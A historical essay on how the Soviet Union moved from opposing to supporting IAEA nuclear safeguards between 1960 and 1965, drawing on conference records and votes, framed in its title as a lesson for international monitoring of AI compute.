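# The Soviet turn toward IAEA safeguards in the early 1960s and what it suggests for monitoring AI compute

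## The IAEA and its inspection powers before 1963

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that promotes civil uses of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. It grew out of a speech that US President Dwight Eisenhower gave to the United Nations in December 1953, and it began work in 1957. Before 1963, its inspection powers looked strong in its founding treaty but were weak in almost every other respect. The Soviet Union was a founding member but resisted those powers for years. In June 1963 it voted to extend them, and historians still offer different reasons for the change. The episode is also relevant to what it would take for the United States and China to let an international body monitor AI compute, meaning the specialised chips and calculations that developers use to train and run AI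 models.

### How a civil reactor yields weapons material

Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. Reactors normally run on natural uranium or on slightly enriched uranium, in which the share of uranium-235 has been raised. Neither is normally used in bombs. But as the IAEA (1960) explained in its bulletin, some of the uranium-238 turns into plutonium inside the reactor. Plutonium can be used in weapons, and a chemical plant can extract it from the spent fuel, a step known as reprocessing. Thorium can yield another weapons material, uranium-233. Some research reactors pose a more direct risk because they use uranium enriched to 90 per cent, so their fresh fuel is already close to weapons material.

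Safeguards are the accounting, reporting and inspection used to show that civil nuclear material and plants are not diverted to a weapons programme. They cannot physically stop a government from taking plutonium out of its own reactor. A State Department advisory committee under the physicist Henry Smyth described their technical aim as detecting the diversion within a reasonable time afterwards. Congress reprinted the committee's report in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *United States Policy Toward the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1962).

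*The Agency's Safeguards* (1961), the IAEA's first set of safeguards rules, usually known as INFCIRC/26, set out four measures. The agency first examined the plant's design to check that the plant would not further a military purpose and that inspectors could do their job there. The state then kept records of how the plant ran and of the material that came in, went out and stayed. It sent the agency reports drawn from both sets of records, normally twice a year, and had to report any unusual loss within 48 hours. Finally, inspectors visited the plant, audited the records, tested the measuring instruments, and weighed and sampled the material.

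A physicist can estimate from the operating record how much plutonium the reactor should have made, then compare that estimate with the amount the state declares in its accounts and the amount found through sampling. A discrepancy between any two of these figures needs an explanation. Smyth told Congress that a prudent plant manager would do most of this anyway, and that the only real objection to international inspection was "a psychological and political one".

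### What the Statute allowed

The agency's founding treaty, the United Nations' *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1957), divided authority between two bodies. All member states met once a year in the General Conference, with one vote each. The Conference approved the budget and elected part of the Board of Governors, but on most other matters it could only discuss and recommend. The Board, which had 23 members in the early 1960s, carried out the agency's functions, including approving safeguards rules and agreements. Five seats went to the states most advanced in atomic technology, and others went to the leading state in each region not represented by those five, to uranium producers and to a supplier of technical assistance. The Conference elected the remaining ten members. Most Board decisions needed a simple majority and no member had a veto, so Soviet opposition could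 delay the safeguards rules but could not block them alone. A Director General ran the staff. Sterling Cole, a former US congressman, held the post until late 1961, when the scientist Sigvard Eklund took over.

Article XII of the Statute gave the agency's inspectors "access at all times to all places and data", and to anyone whose job involved safeguarded material or equipment. The agency could approve the method a state used to reprocess spent fuel, and could require the state to deposit with the agency any plutonium it did not need for peaceful uses. Inspectors were to report any violation to the Director General, who would pass the report to the Board. The Board would call on the state to remedy the violation and would inform all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still did nothing, the Board could cut off assistance and ask for the material back, and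 the agency could suspend the state's membership rights.

The article's opening words confined these powers to agency projects and to arrangements where the parties had asked for safeguards. Inspections could therefore begin in three ways: a state obtained material or equipment through the agency, two states asked the agency to police a deal between them, or a state volunteered its own plants. Joining the agency did not in itself subject a state to inspection. A government could sit on the Board and vote on the rules for other states while running any number of uninspected reactors that it had built itself or bought elsewhere. The IAEA noted in INFCIRC/26 that the rules became legally binding only when a state signed an agreement that contained them.

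In 1953, Eisenhower imagined the IAEA as a bank of scarce nuclear material that would supply states with fuel if they accepted inspection. The Smyth committee concluded that this plan had wrongly assumed that demand for reactor fuel would soon be widespread and that uranium would stay scarce. The cost of nuclear power fell much more slowly than planners expected, while prospectors found large uranium reserves in the United States, Canada and elsewhere. David Fischer, a South African diplomat, helped to draft the agency's Statute, ran its external relations for more than two decades and later wrote its official *History of the IAEA*. In *Looking back* (1987), he wrote that in 1957 and the years just after it, the agency had no safeguards and nothing to safeguard.

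### Bilateral safeguards and EURATOM

Most states that wanted a reactor went to the United States instead of the IAEA. In the four years between Eisenhower's speech and the agency's opening, the United States signed two-country agreements on nuclear cooperation. By the end of 1959 it had agreements with 42 countries, according to Fischer (2007), in *Nuclear Safeguards*. These agreements required safeguards, but American inspectors applied them. Inspections by the supplier under its own agreement with the customer are called bilateral safeguards.

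Customers had reasons to prefer the bilateral channel. Cole told Congress in 1962 that foreign officials expected Washington to treat their requests quickly and generously, although looking beholden to one government did not help them at home. Leland Haworth of the US Atomic Energy Commission testified that many countries had more confidence in the bilateral channel. The two partners could agree to hand inspections over to the IAEA. Japan had proposed this as early as 1958, and the United States agreed to do it once the agency was ready. Until then, each new bilateral agreement deprived the agency of a possible client.

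The larger loss came in Western Europe, the only region outside North America and the Soviet Union with plans for large-scale nuclear energy. Six states there, including West Germany, had formed the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM), which negotiated a joint power programme with the United States in 1958. The target was 1,000 megawatts of electrical capacity by the end of 1963. The dispute was over who would inspect the American fuel and equipment. In May 1958 Cole protested to Eisenhower and to the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, Lewis Strauss. The American member of the Board, Robert McKinney, cabled that without a compromise "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished". At a meeting in Washington on 6 June, Strauss sided with Cole, arguing that if EURATOM could inspect itself, other regions might form their own atomic organisations to escape international inspection.

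They lost because the State Department and the President backed EURATOM. The *History of the IAEA* gives several reasons for this choice, and ranks highest the wish to bind a democratic Germany into Western Europe. There was also a strong practical argument, since EURATOM already had a working safeguards system in 1958 and the IAEA had none. EURATOM's *Agreement for Cooperation* (1958), signed with the US government on 8 November of that year, left inspection to EURATOM, which promised to consult the IAEA and to aim for a "reasonably compatible" system. The two parties had also reaffirmed their dedication to the IAEA's objectives in a memorandum that May. Neither document gave IAEA inspectors access to nuclear facilities. Agency safeguards did not apply in most of Western Europe until 1978, so for the time being the agency could not monitor the West German nuclear industry.

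### The rules of 1961

In January 1959 the IAEA's Board approved improvised safeguards for a small Japanese research reactor using Canadian uranium. This took days of argument, which persuaded a number of governors that the agency needed a standard system. Drafting one took two years. One working group, under the Norwegian scientist Gunnar Randers, produced a text called *Agency Safeguards Against Diversion*. The British representative attached a complaint that it left too many questions to case-by-case decision. The Board approved the final version, INFCIRC/26, on 31 January 1961.

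The IAEA's early safeguards rules covered only reactors with a heat output below 100 megawatts, the nuclear material in them and small research facilities. A reactor of that size generates perhaps 30 megawatts of electricity, so the limit excluded most of the power stations utilities were then planning. The Board later extended the rules to larger reactors. The early rules included no procedures for reprocessing or enrichment plants, the two kinds of facility that produce material a bomb-maker can use directly, and they permanently exempted mines and ore-processing plants.

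Small quantities of nuclear material were also exempt. Natural uranium supplied by the Agency was not safeguarded until a state's peaceful stock passed 10 tonnes, up from 2 tonnes in the draft that went to the General Conference in September 1960. For plutonium, uranium-233 and fully enriched uranium, the threshold was 200 grams. For uranium of lower enrichment, the equivalent amount was 0.2/*e*² kilograms, where *e* is the fraction of uranium-235, which comes to 5 kilograms at 20 per cent enrichment and 125 kilograms at 4 per cent. Between 200 grams and 1 kilogram, a state had to submit one report a year but faced no routine inspections. Reactors below 3 megawatts were also exempt, up to a total of 6 megawatts per country.

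Above those thresholds, the number of visits rose with the amount of material. A reactor that used or could produce between 1 and 5 kilograms a year received at most one routine inspection annually, and each further 5 kilograms added one more, up to six for 25 to 30 kilograms. A graphite power reactor at the 100-megawatt ceiling would have fallen in that top band. Inspections were meant to be frequent enough that the measurement error accumulated between them had a standard deviation of no more than 0.2 kilograms. Since 0.2 is 4 per cent of 5, the drafters seem to have assumed that inspectors could measure to within about 4 per cent. The Nagasaki bomb held roughly 6 kilograms of plutonium, so the scheme allowed about one visit for each bomb's worth of material.

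A separate IAEA text, *The Agency's Inspectorate* (1961), known as the Inspectors' Document, set the rules for those visits. The Board settled it in June 1961 after 18 months of discussion. It considerably narrowed the Statute's "access at all times". The Director General had to propose each inspector to the state by name, nationality and grade, and the state had 30 days to accept or refuse. The state could also withdraw its consent later at any time. Only repeated refusals that impeded inspection could be referred to the Board. The state was entitled to at least a week's notice of every routine visit, including who was coming, when, and what they would inspect. For a special inspection after an incident, 24 hours' notice was enough. The state chose the inspectors' points of entry and routes, and could send its own officials with them as long as this caused no delay.

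Governments wanted these limits because foreign inspection was new to them. According to the *History of the IAEA*, many were taken aback, even shocked, at the thought of foreigners having a right to enter their most advanced laboratories, and they feared industrial and military espionage. They were more reluctant because the nuclear powers, Western Europe and the Soviet allies would all be exempt. How much the limits hampered inspectors depended on what they were looking for. A week's warning does limited harm to a stock-check, because missing plutonium will still be missing a week later unless the state has other plutonium to put in its place. It would ruin a search for secret plants, but INFCIRC/26 gave inspectors no right to make one and let them go only where safeguards already applied.

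### The agency in 1961–62

The IAEA's inspectors had little to inspect before 1963. They carried out their first safeguards inspection in 1962, checking the design of a Norwegian research reactor that produced almost no power. That year the agency also concluded agreements for research reactors in Pakistan, Yugoslavia and the Congo. The United States volunteered four of its own small reactors so that the inspectors could practise.

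The agency was also short of money and morale. The United States contributed $2 million to $3 million a year to it, while a single American atomic laboratory, Oak Ridge, cost $67.6 million to operate in 1961. In his farewell speech, recorded in the UN General Assembly's *1062nd Plenary Meeting* (1961), Cole regretted that the agency lacked unity of purpose and that members had not paid enough into its voluntary fund to expand training and technical assistance.

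The Smyth committee thought the agency technically competent and its safeguards sound as far as they went, but it warned that the safeguards system could break down within a few years if enough uranium sellers dropped the inspection requirement to win sales. The world by then had more uranium than it needed, sellers were eager, and some believed that inspection put buyers off.

The US government's own commitment to IAEA safeguards was uncertain. At the hearing on the report in August 1962, Harlan Cleveland, the Assistant Secretary of State responsible, admitted that the government had not pushed hard to bring the agency into its bilateral agreements. It was discussing a 300-megawatt power station with India at the time, and Cleveland could not say whether IAEA safeguards would apply. They could not have applied under INFCIRC/26 as it stood, because the plant was far too big. Representative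 Craig Hosmer pointed out that if American fuel went to a safeguarded reactor abroad and came home for reprocessing, IAEA inspectors might want to follow it into US plants that also served the weapons programme. Smyth called this "a real difficulty".

Cole, by then a private citizen, was the most hopeful witness. He had the impression that governments previously hostile to safeguards, the most powerful of which was the Soviet Union, might now view them more favourably, and he urged Washington to reopen talks with them.

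## The Soviet case against international inspection

Cole's hopes looked misplaced within weeks. On 19 September 1962 Vassily Emelyanov, the scientist who represented the Soviet Union on the IAEA's Board, told the General Conference that safeguards were premature and "a monstrous bureaucratic arrangement that would impede scientific activity". He said that governments had founded the agency to promote the peaceful uses of atomic energy, that the Statute put control second, and that the United States had spent five years trying to persuade everyone of the reverse. He compared this to a shop in a Japanese proverb that hangs a ram's head at the door and sells dog-meat. The IAEA's *Official Record of the Sixty-Fifth Plenary Meeting* (1962) summarizes his speech in English, in the third person.

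He also said that in three years the agency had acted as a middleman for only six supplies of nuclear material or equipment, and that in three of those cases the Board had already released the recipient from safeguards. The rules called for a general review in 1962, but there was nothing to review. Meanwhile, an Egyptian request for help with a regional training centre had been pending for two years.

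Western delegates disputed little of this. Canada's Margaret Meagher said that inspectors had made their first three inspections that year, but she agreed that this was too little experience for a review. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, also thought a review premature, according to the IAEA's *Official Record of the Sixty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1962). The two sides differed over the cause, which Emelyanov said was the Western preoccupation with control. Yet he also listed, with some pride, the 30 agreements and contracts under which the Soviet Union was working directly with 14 countries. The agency had little to inspect partly because both superpowers worked directly with other countries instead of through it.

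### The charge of Western control

Emelyanov had set out this charge most fully in September 1960, when the General Conference was debating the draft of INFCIRC/26. According to the IAEA's *Official Record of the Thirty-Ninth Plenary Meeting* (1960), he began with the terms on which the United States supplied reactors and fuel, which let American inspectors enter every site where a customer used the material and see the operating records and research results. Citing a French legal expert, he said that the Netherlands, Australia and Switzerland also had to cede to the United States their rights in any invention they made with American information, equipment or material. He said customers resented such terms, so Washington wanted to exercise the same control under an international flag. The IAEA's *Official Record of the Forty-Fourth Plenary Meeting* (1960) shows that eight days later he added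 that most governments backing the draft had such agreements and were exchanging one yoke for another that they hoped would be lighter.

Much of this description was accurate. The United States was the main sponsor of safeguards, had installed an American as Director General in 1957 over Soviet objections, and could usually find a majority. The Byelorussian delegate also made a fair point that the Board, which would apply the rules, consisted mainly of suppliers. Emelyanov did not mention his best evidence in any of these three speeches, which was that Washington had allowed EURATOM to inspect itself.

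His conclusion was weaker, because the United States already had the right to send its own inspectors into its customers' reactors. If it handed the job to the IAEA, it would share control with a Board on which the Soviet Union and India sat, and the host state could refuse any inspector. Some customers wanted the change. Norway's delegate announced that his government and Denmark's had each agreed to negotiate a transfer with Washington, according to the IAEA's *Official Record of the Fortieth Plenary Meeting* (1960). The delegate also pointed out that the Statute opened with two objectives, promoting peaceful uses and ensuring that the agency's help served no military purpose, which undercut the claim that control was secondary.

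Canada's delegate, Max Wershof, was blunter. He said he had heard Emelyanov's speech "at least ten times", beginning with the 1956 conference that approved the Statute. He argued that the Soviet Union said it favoured safeguards because it had signed the Statute, but that every argument it made was a reason not to have signed.

### The burden on developing countries

Emelyanov argued in 1960 that poorer countries had to give up sovereignty to get American help, and that many preferred to go without. By the end of 1959 the United States had delivered 309 kilograms of uranium-235 abroad, more than 270 of them to France, Canada and West Germany. Malaya was the only less-developed country that had received any as a gift, and it got less than 10 grams. The Soviet Union had supplied 1,800 kilograms of enriched uranium fuel elements and had helped seven countries start up research reactors.

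The comparison favoured Moscow because the American figure counts only the uranium-235, while the Soviet figure gives the weight of fuel elements. At 10 per cent enrichment, 1,800 kilograms of uranium would contain 180 kilograms of uranium-235. France, Canada and West Germany also had much larger nuclear programmes than Malaya, which explains the American pattern at least as well as a fear of inspectors does.

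One of his two examples of what inspection would mean in practice was a research reactor in neutral Austria that used highly enriched uranium and had just started up. He said that under the proposed rules, inspectors would have to visit it every two months to check that Austria was not making bombs, which he considered humiliating and absurd. Under the rules the Board adopted four months later, only plants handling the most material faced six visits a year, and a small research reactor would have had one at most.

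Emelyanov's 1962 example was more telling. Scientists at NORA, an experimental Norwegian reactor started with some help from the agency, needed to remove and rearrange fuel elements for measurements. He said the safeguards document required the Board's approval for this, so they had to stop and wait for its next meeting. Meagher did not address the story in her reply. If his account was accurate, the rule was bad, but the Board could have fixed it without giving up inspection. The story was also hard to reconcile with his claim, in the same speech, that safeguards had "found no application in two years".

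Britain's delegate, Michaels, had answered the general complaint in 1960. He said scientists at a research reactor would only have to keep records, which they needed anyway, and report to the agency from time to time. He added that a country asking for help could express its views while negotiating its agreement.

Developing countries did not all see inspection as a burden, either. In 1962 the Pakistani physicist Abdus Salam told the Conference that by 1965, 14 reactors of more than 25 megawatts would be running in countries without nuclear weapons. He said those reactors could be used to make weapons, and that neither national assurances nor bilateral agreements could entirely remove the risk. He appealed to the governments concerned to let resident teams of scientists observe the reactors. His proposal was much more intrusive than anything in INFCIRC/26.

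### Inspectors, inspected and the Baruch Plan

Homi Bhabha, who led India's atomic programme, said in 1960 that the proposed system was non-discriminatory in form but would be very discriminatory in practice. Safeguards were attached to supplies, so they applied to countries that needed outside help but not to those that could build their own plants. Emelyanov put the objection in more political terms. He said that unless governments banned nuclear weapons and destroyed their stocks, safeguards would divide the world into the inspecting countries, which had the bomb, and the inspected, which were mainly poor.

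The charge was true, but the exempt states included the Soviet Union and its allies. The United States at least made a gesture by volunteering four reactors for inspection, while the Soviet Union offered none. The U.S. government's *Report of the United States to the Fourth Regular Session* records that its delegate John McCone announced the offer in 1960. Seaborg later said that the aim was to show that the system was acceptable. The offer did not cover American weapons plants. Emelyanov called the Board's acceptance of it senseless and complained that all the members would have to pay for the inspections, rather than welcoming the offer as a step towards equality.

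Soviet diplomats had insisted since 1946 that disarmament come before inspection. In 1962 Emelyanov asked for general and complete disarmament "under strict international control", with checks at every stage. He therefore objected to inspection before disarmament, but not to inspection in principle.

In June of that year the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. It proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and control the world's uranium and thorium. The authority could punish violators, and no great power could veto its decisions. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. For Stalin, who had ordered his own bomb programme the previous August, the plan meant handing Soviet plants to a body that the West would probably dominate.

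Six days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse sequence. States would first sign a convention outlawing nuclear weapons and destroy any they had within three months of its entry into force. The commission would turn to controls only after that. Only the United States had any bombs, so it alone would have had to disarm. In June 1947 Moscow did propose that states report on their nuclear programmes and admit inspectors. Fischer compares this to the system that most countries accepted two decades later, except that it would have covered the superpowers as well. Washington and its allies rejected the controls as inadequate.

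Emelyanov did not mention Baruch in these speeches. The most direct testimony for a link comes from Roland Timerbaev, who joined the Soviet Foreign Ministry's United Nations desk in the late 1940s and later negotiated on safeguards. At 79, he told Hooper and Rissanen (2007), in *Transcript of Interview with Roland Timerbaev*, that Moscow had been "kind of afraid" of the very intrusive safeguards in Baruch's plan. He was well placed to know, but his memory was not always reliable. He recalled that Moscow received Eisenhower's 1953 speech well, whereas Fischer describes the first Soviet reactions as dismissive. IAEA inspectors could not enter a Soviet plant without an invitation, so Moscow was probably worried about the precedent.

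Western delegates mostly refused to discuss disarmament in Vienna. Seaborg said that doing so would complicate the work of the 18-nation committee then negotiating in Geneva. Michaels did engage with the argument, and called safeguards a step toward controlled disarmament. Emelyanov thought that such talk would lull the public into believing that disarmament had begun. Michaels had the better case on the technical point, because a ban on nuclear weapons would itself require inspectors in civil reactors, which a state could use to make plutonium for new bombs.

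### How Moscow policed its own exports

The Soviet Union supplied reactors and fuel to other countries without sending inspectors to check how they were used. Emelyanov explained in 1960 that, by accepting the Statute, a state promised not to use the agency's help for military purposes, and that Moscow considered this promise a sufficient safeguard. Fischer and Timerbaev both report that customers also had to return their used fuel to the Soviet Union, a condition Emelyanov did not mention. Their accounts are not fully independent, because Timerbaev read the draft of Fischer's book.

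Requiring customers to return spent fuel served much of the purpose of inspection. A customer that sent its fuel back had no chance to separate the plutonium in it. Soviet officials could check the fuel returned against the fuel they had supplied, without any foreigner having to enter the customer's laboratories.

This method could not show what the customer did with fresh fuel, or whether it had put its own uranium into the reactor to make additional plutonium. It also relied on the customer to keep returning fuel after relations soured. In 1962, Emelyanov praised Soviet-built research centres in countries including China, which tested a nuclear bomb two years later.

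It also came with more conditions than he implied. Bhabha had protested in 1956 that the IAEA's right to call in surplus plutonium would let "23 gentlemen in Vienna" dominate the states they helped. Soviet customers gave up all their plutonium to a single government. They may have minded this less because it involved no inspectors. Moscow also had a reason to keep its terms easy. Timerbaev said that American reactor exports were mostly business, while Soviet exports were mostly a way of expanding influence.

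### The votes and the alliance with India

India had fought for weaker safeguards while the Soviet position was still shifting. In 1955 the Soviet Union was willing, at least in principle, to commit itself to a strong system. Its support had weakened by the time governments settled the Statute in 1956, but Bhabha's Indian delegation did most of the arguing against strong safeguards. India wanted to negotiate safeguards case by case and to exempt natural uranium, which it planned to use in its CIRUS reactor.

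The same pattern held once the agency opened. On 27 June 1958 India proposed that the Board not set up a safeguards division for the time being. The Soviet Union, its allies, Egypt and Indonesia backed the proposal, but the Board rejected it by 17 votes to 6. In January 1959 the Board approved the improvised safeguards for Japan's research reactor by 16 to 2, with 4 abstentions. When it provisionally approved the general rules in 1960, seven members abstained or did not vote, according to Emelyanov, and four of those had spoken against the draft.

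The General Conference vote of 30 September 1960 is the most revealing because the record lists each country's vote. The resolution, which invited the Board to put the rules into effect after considering the delegates' views, passed by 43 votes to 19, with 2 abstentions. Eight of the opponents belonged to the Soviet bloc, including Ukraine and Byelorussia, which had their own seats. The other 11 were Afghanistan, Burma, Ceylon, Cuba, Ghana, India, Indonesia, Iraq, Morocco, the United Arab Republic (Egypt and Syria) and Yugoslavia.

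The roll call did not bear out Emelyanov's claim to the delegates that only America's military allies defended control. Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland, all neutral, voted in favour, although he had just cited three of them as doubters. So did every Latin American country that voted, apart from Cuba. His claim was closer to the truth in Africa, where only South Africa voted in favour. He also exaggerated when he said that the minority represented most of mankind. Its 19 countries had roughly a third of the world's people, and would have had a majority only with mainland China, which was not a member.

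The vote also overstates the opposition to inspection itself. Only 14 countries voted against the resolution in committee. Indonesia, Iraq and Yugoslavia abstained there, then voted against it in the full Conference. Iraq's delegate said he had expected a vote on a rival draft from five Asian and African states, and Yugoslavia's delegate said he would have supported that draft, but the committee never voted on it. Indonesia's delegate said his country did not oppose safeguards in principle. Poland, which voted with Moscow, had said much the same a week earlier, and wanted safeguards in proportion to the help the agency gave.

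Timerbaev recalled that the Soviet Union was "mostly supporting" countries such as India, Egypt and Mexico, which objected far more strongly than it did, although Soviet ministries disagreed among themselves. The record on the detailed rules fits his account. India proposed the specific limits, including that safeguards should cover nuclear material but not equipment, and Moscow supported them with votes and speeches. The demand for disarmament first, however, was Moscow's own and predated the agency. India wanted to run its reactors without inspectors, while the Soviet Union was exempt whatever happened. Opposing safeguards therefore did Moscow little harm at the time and won it friends among the newly independent states.

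### The quarrel over Eklund

The choice of Cole's successor in 1961 mattered for safeguards because the Director General proposed the inspectors and received their reports. The United States backed Sigvard Eklund, a Swedish scientist. Moscow had tolerated an American for four years and thought a socialist should be next. It first suggested a three-man leadership under a Bulgarian, then joined a group of African and Asian states in supporting Indonesia's ambassador.

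Eklund's appointment as Director General took up both sittings of the General Conference on 3 October, and the IAEA's *Official Record of the Fifty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1961) shows that delegates had three draft resolutions before them. They confirmed him by 46 votes to 16, with 5 abstentions. Emelyanov walked out and declared that Moscow would boycott Eklund, and that he himself would ignore anything Eklund said or wrote to him. By then, Fischer writes, Soviet officials were describing safeguards as a spider's web that capitalists had designed to throttle the nuclear progress of developing countries.

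The boycott did not last. Fischer says Soviet hostility to Eklund quickly vanished, and Moscow supported his reappointment four times. Even at the 1962 Conference, the mood was better than Emelyanov's remarks on safeguards suggest. The Polish delegate noted that tension inside the agency had eased in recent months. Emelyanov himself proposed a programme of medical centres, physics laboratories and 300 fellowships for developing countries, and the socialist states offered to provide a third of it. Seaborg welcomed the spirit of the proposal.

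## What Moscow did between 1963 and 1966

In 1963 the IAEA's members had a practical reason to reopen the safeguards question, because suppliers were now selling reactors far above the limit of 100 thermal megawatts in INFCIRC/26. The United States and Canada were negotiating sales to India, and Britain was building a power station in Japan. Until the Board extended the rules, inspectors could not enter the plants that would produce large amounts of plutonium.

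### When the Board decided

Fischer writes in his official history that the Board agreed in February 1963, with three abstentions and no dissenting votes, that the rules should cover reactors of any size. In June, he writes, the Soviet Union joined the others in provisionally approving the revised text. The IAEA gave a different account in its bulletin that year. It reported that a group of experts met in Vienna in February under Gunnar Randers of Norway, with members from Brazil, Czechoslovakia, France, India, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. A majority agreed on a draft. The Board gave its provisional approval only in June, when it also decided to review the whole safeguards system in 1964.

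The bulletin is probably right. It appeared within months of the events, while Fischer's source for the February vote was a book from 1971. He says that this vote also committed the Board to a review, which the bulletin dates to June, so he may have counted one decision twice. He may also have been thinking of the Board's final approval in February 1964. A preliminary Board decision in February 1963 is still possible, but the Conference papers from that September mention only one approval, which they call provisional.

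The date affects how early we can say Moscow changed its mind. If nobody on the Board dissented in February, the Soviet Union had already stopped resisting by then. If the bulletin's dating is right, we know only that a Soviet expert took part in February, and he may not have agreed with the majority. According to the IAEA's *Official Record of the Seventy-Seventh Plenary Meeting* (1963), Homi Bhabha later said that four of the eight experts, whom he did not name, wanted to re-examine the rule that attached safeguards to equipment as well as nuclear material. India's expert was surely one, and because Moscow had backed India on this point, the Soviet and Czechoslovak experts are the obvious candidates for two of the others.

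In its June decision, the Board extended the rules immediately and promised that equipment would get special attention in the 1964 review. Both sides gained something, so Moscow's vote may have been partly a bargain.

### What the Soviet Union voted for in June

The new text kept most of INFCIRC/26 unchanged and set out how it would apply to large reactors. A state would send the agency up to 12 routine reports a year, and up to four progress reports a year while it was building the reactor. The drafters extended the old inspection scale, which added one visit a year for every 5 kilograms of material. Once the scale gave more than 12 visits a year, inspectors would have access at all times.

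That point came at about 60 kilograms a year. A 100-megawatt graphite reactor could produce nearly half as much, so the British-built station at Tokai-Mura in Japan, with a heat output of 585 megawatts, would easily exceed 60 kilograms. Vassily Emelyanov voted for unlimited access to large power stations less than three years after calling six visits a year to an Austrian reactor humiliating. The host state could still refuse individual inspectors.

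Another provision covered unsafeguarded reactors that burned some safeguarded fuel. If a fifth of the fissile isotopes in the core came from safeguarded material, a fifth of the plutonium produced would come under safeguards. If the share was above 30 per cent, all the plutonium would. Safeguards also applied to later generations of plutonium, so a state could not escape them by burning safeguarded plutonium in a large reactor to make more.

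Emelyanov explained his vote by telling the Board that, as the governors knew, the Soviet Union had always regarded safeguards as the agency's most important task. Nine months earlier, he had called them a monstrous bureaucratic arrangement, and Fischer says the new claim startled the audience. The story comes from a 1980 book by the French nuclear official Bertrand Goldschmidt, so the wording may not be exact. The claim let Moscow change its position without admitting the change, and it did not explain why Moscow had changed.

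### Emelyanov's silence in September

The Board sent the extension to the General Conference, which met that September. Emelyanov spoke on the 26th, seven weeks after the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. According to the IAEA's *Official Record of the Seventy-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1963), he praised the treaty at length and said that it had created a better atmosphere for the agency's work. He then criticised the agency for leaving 64 per cent of its voluntary contributions for 1962 unspent at the end of that year, and for paying for research on subjects such as the irradiation of chrysanthemums, which he thought as useful to members "as hair on a tortoise's back". He also said that the Soviet Union would not pay one cent towards technical assistance if the Conference made contributions to it compulsory.

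Emelyanov did not mention the extension of safeguards, although it was on the agenda and he had voted for it in June. Safeguards had been a main target of his speeches in 1960 and 1962, so his silence was a real change. The speaker before him, Tohamy of the United Arab Republic, had said that the extension would create "a fictitious feeling of security" without limiting the major powers' weapons production, and wanted to put it off until the 1964 review. Tohamy's argument was close to the Soviet case of the year before, but Emelyanov neither supported nor answered it.

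Emelyanov may have considered the matter settled and preferred to talk about the treaty and the budget, but more likely he did not want to argue in public with countries that had voted alongside Moscow for five years. The second explanation also fits his complaint, in the same speech, that the agency was starting to look like an organisation that neglected "its main function", which he defined as promoting the peaceful use of atomic energy. If Goldschmidt's story is accurate, he had told the Board in June that safeguards were the most important task. He seems to have told each audience what it wanted to hear, since supporters of safeguards had long held a majority on the Board, while many developing countries in the Conference wanted technical help above all.

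Poland was more open. Its delegate, Billig, told the Conference later that day that everyone agreed on safeguards for reactors above 100 megawatts. He added that inspection should respect national sovereignty and serve only to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. He was wrong that everyone agreed, since Indonesia's delegate had just said that his country opposed safeguards in principle, a harder line than it had taken in 1960. Bhabha then said that India could not accept the extension in its present form, and that it was irrational to extend a system a few months before reviewing its basis. Fischer writes that India did not object to the extension, but Bhabha plainly did. India was buying an American power station at Tarapur and had agreed in principle to IAEA safeguards on it, but wanted them to apply only to the fuel and plutonium.

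By late September, Moscow had quietly split from its main ally on safeguards. Meanwhile, it was working openly with the Western powers on disarmament. The IAEA's *Official Record of the Seventy-Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1964) mentions a draft resolution on the economic and social effects of disarmament, which the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain submitted together. A year earlier, Western delegates had mostly refused to discuss disarmament in Vienna. Britain's Roger Makins still advised the agency to proceed cautiously and expected its role to be technical. The West was therefore conceding a little on disarmament while Moscow conceded on inspection, although there is no evidence that the two sides traded one for the other.

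### The vote of 30 September

Seventeen states sponsored the resolution on safeguards, including the United States, Britain, Senegal and Thailand. No member of the Soviet bloc is on the list of sponsors in the committee's report, the IAEA's *Extension of the Agency's Safeguard System* (1963). India proposed two amendments. The sponsors agreed to mention them in the resolution, and India did not insist on a vote. The committee then approved the text by 51 votes to 3, with 3 abstentions.

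The full Conference adopted it on 30 September by 57 votes to 4, with 6 abstentions. The IAEA's *Official Record of the Eightieth Plenary Meeting* (1964) gives only these totals, so the opponents cannot be identified with certainty. Judging from the debate, the most likely are the United Arab Republic and Indonesia. India may also have voted against, but it had won a concession in committee and may have abstained or voted in favour.

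The totals suggest that the Soviet bloc voted for the extension, unless it split or stayed away. The bloc had cast eight votes against INFCIRC/26 in 1960, but only four countries opposed the extension and six abstained, so eight countries voting together could not have been in either group. The bloc was probably present, because eight countries voted against the scale of contributions that same afternoon and nine voted against the regular budget. Those numbers are about the size of the bloc, and Emelyanov had complained most about money.

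Eleven states outside the bloc had opposed the rules in 1960, but only four states in all voted no in 1963, so at least seven of the eleven had also stopped voting no. Some of them may have followed Moscow, and the mildness of the resolution probably helped as well. Fischer says the Conference endorsed the extension, but the text, the IAEA's *Extension of the Agency's Safeguards System* (1963), only took note of it and invited the Board to consider the delegates' views and India's amendments before putting the new rules into effect. A vote for this committed a government to very little. The Soviet votes in the Board are better evidence of a change, since the Board made the rules.

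### The review and INFCIRC/66

The Board gave the extension its final approval on 26 February 1964 and, on the same day, set up a working group for the promised review, again under Randers. The text that the IAEA published that April had the same limits on reports and inspections as the June draft, so India had not managed to weaken them.

The working group finished the replacement for INFCIRC/26 in less than a year, after the original had taken two years of quarrelling. On 25 February 1965 the Board provisionally approved the new rules, later known as INFCIRC/66, by 22 votes to none, with South Africa and Switzerland abstaining. Neither the Soviet Union nor India opposed them. The General Conference endorsed the rules unanimously in September, and the Board gave its final approval, also unanimously.

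Soviet support made this much easier, and so did the contents of the text. The IAEA's *Safeguards* (1965), which reproduces it, shows how the drafters handled the dispute over equipment. The list of what came under safeguards now consisted entirely of nuclear material, but it included any material that a state produced, processed or used in a reactor or other major plant supplied under an agency agreement. India could say that safeguards no longer attached to equipment as such, while a country that imported a reactor would still have inspectors in it, even if it supplied all the fuel itself.

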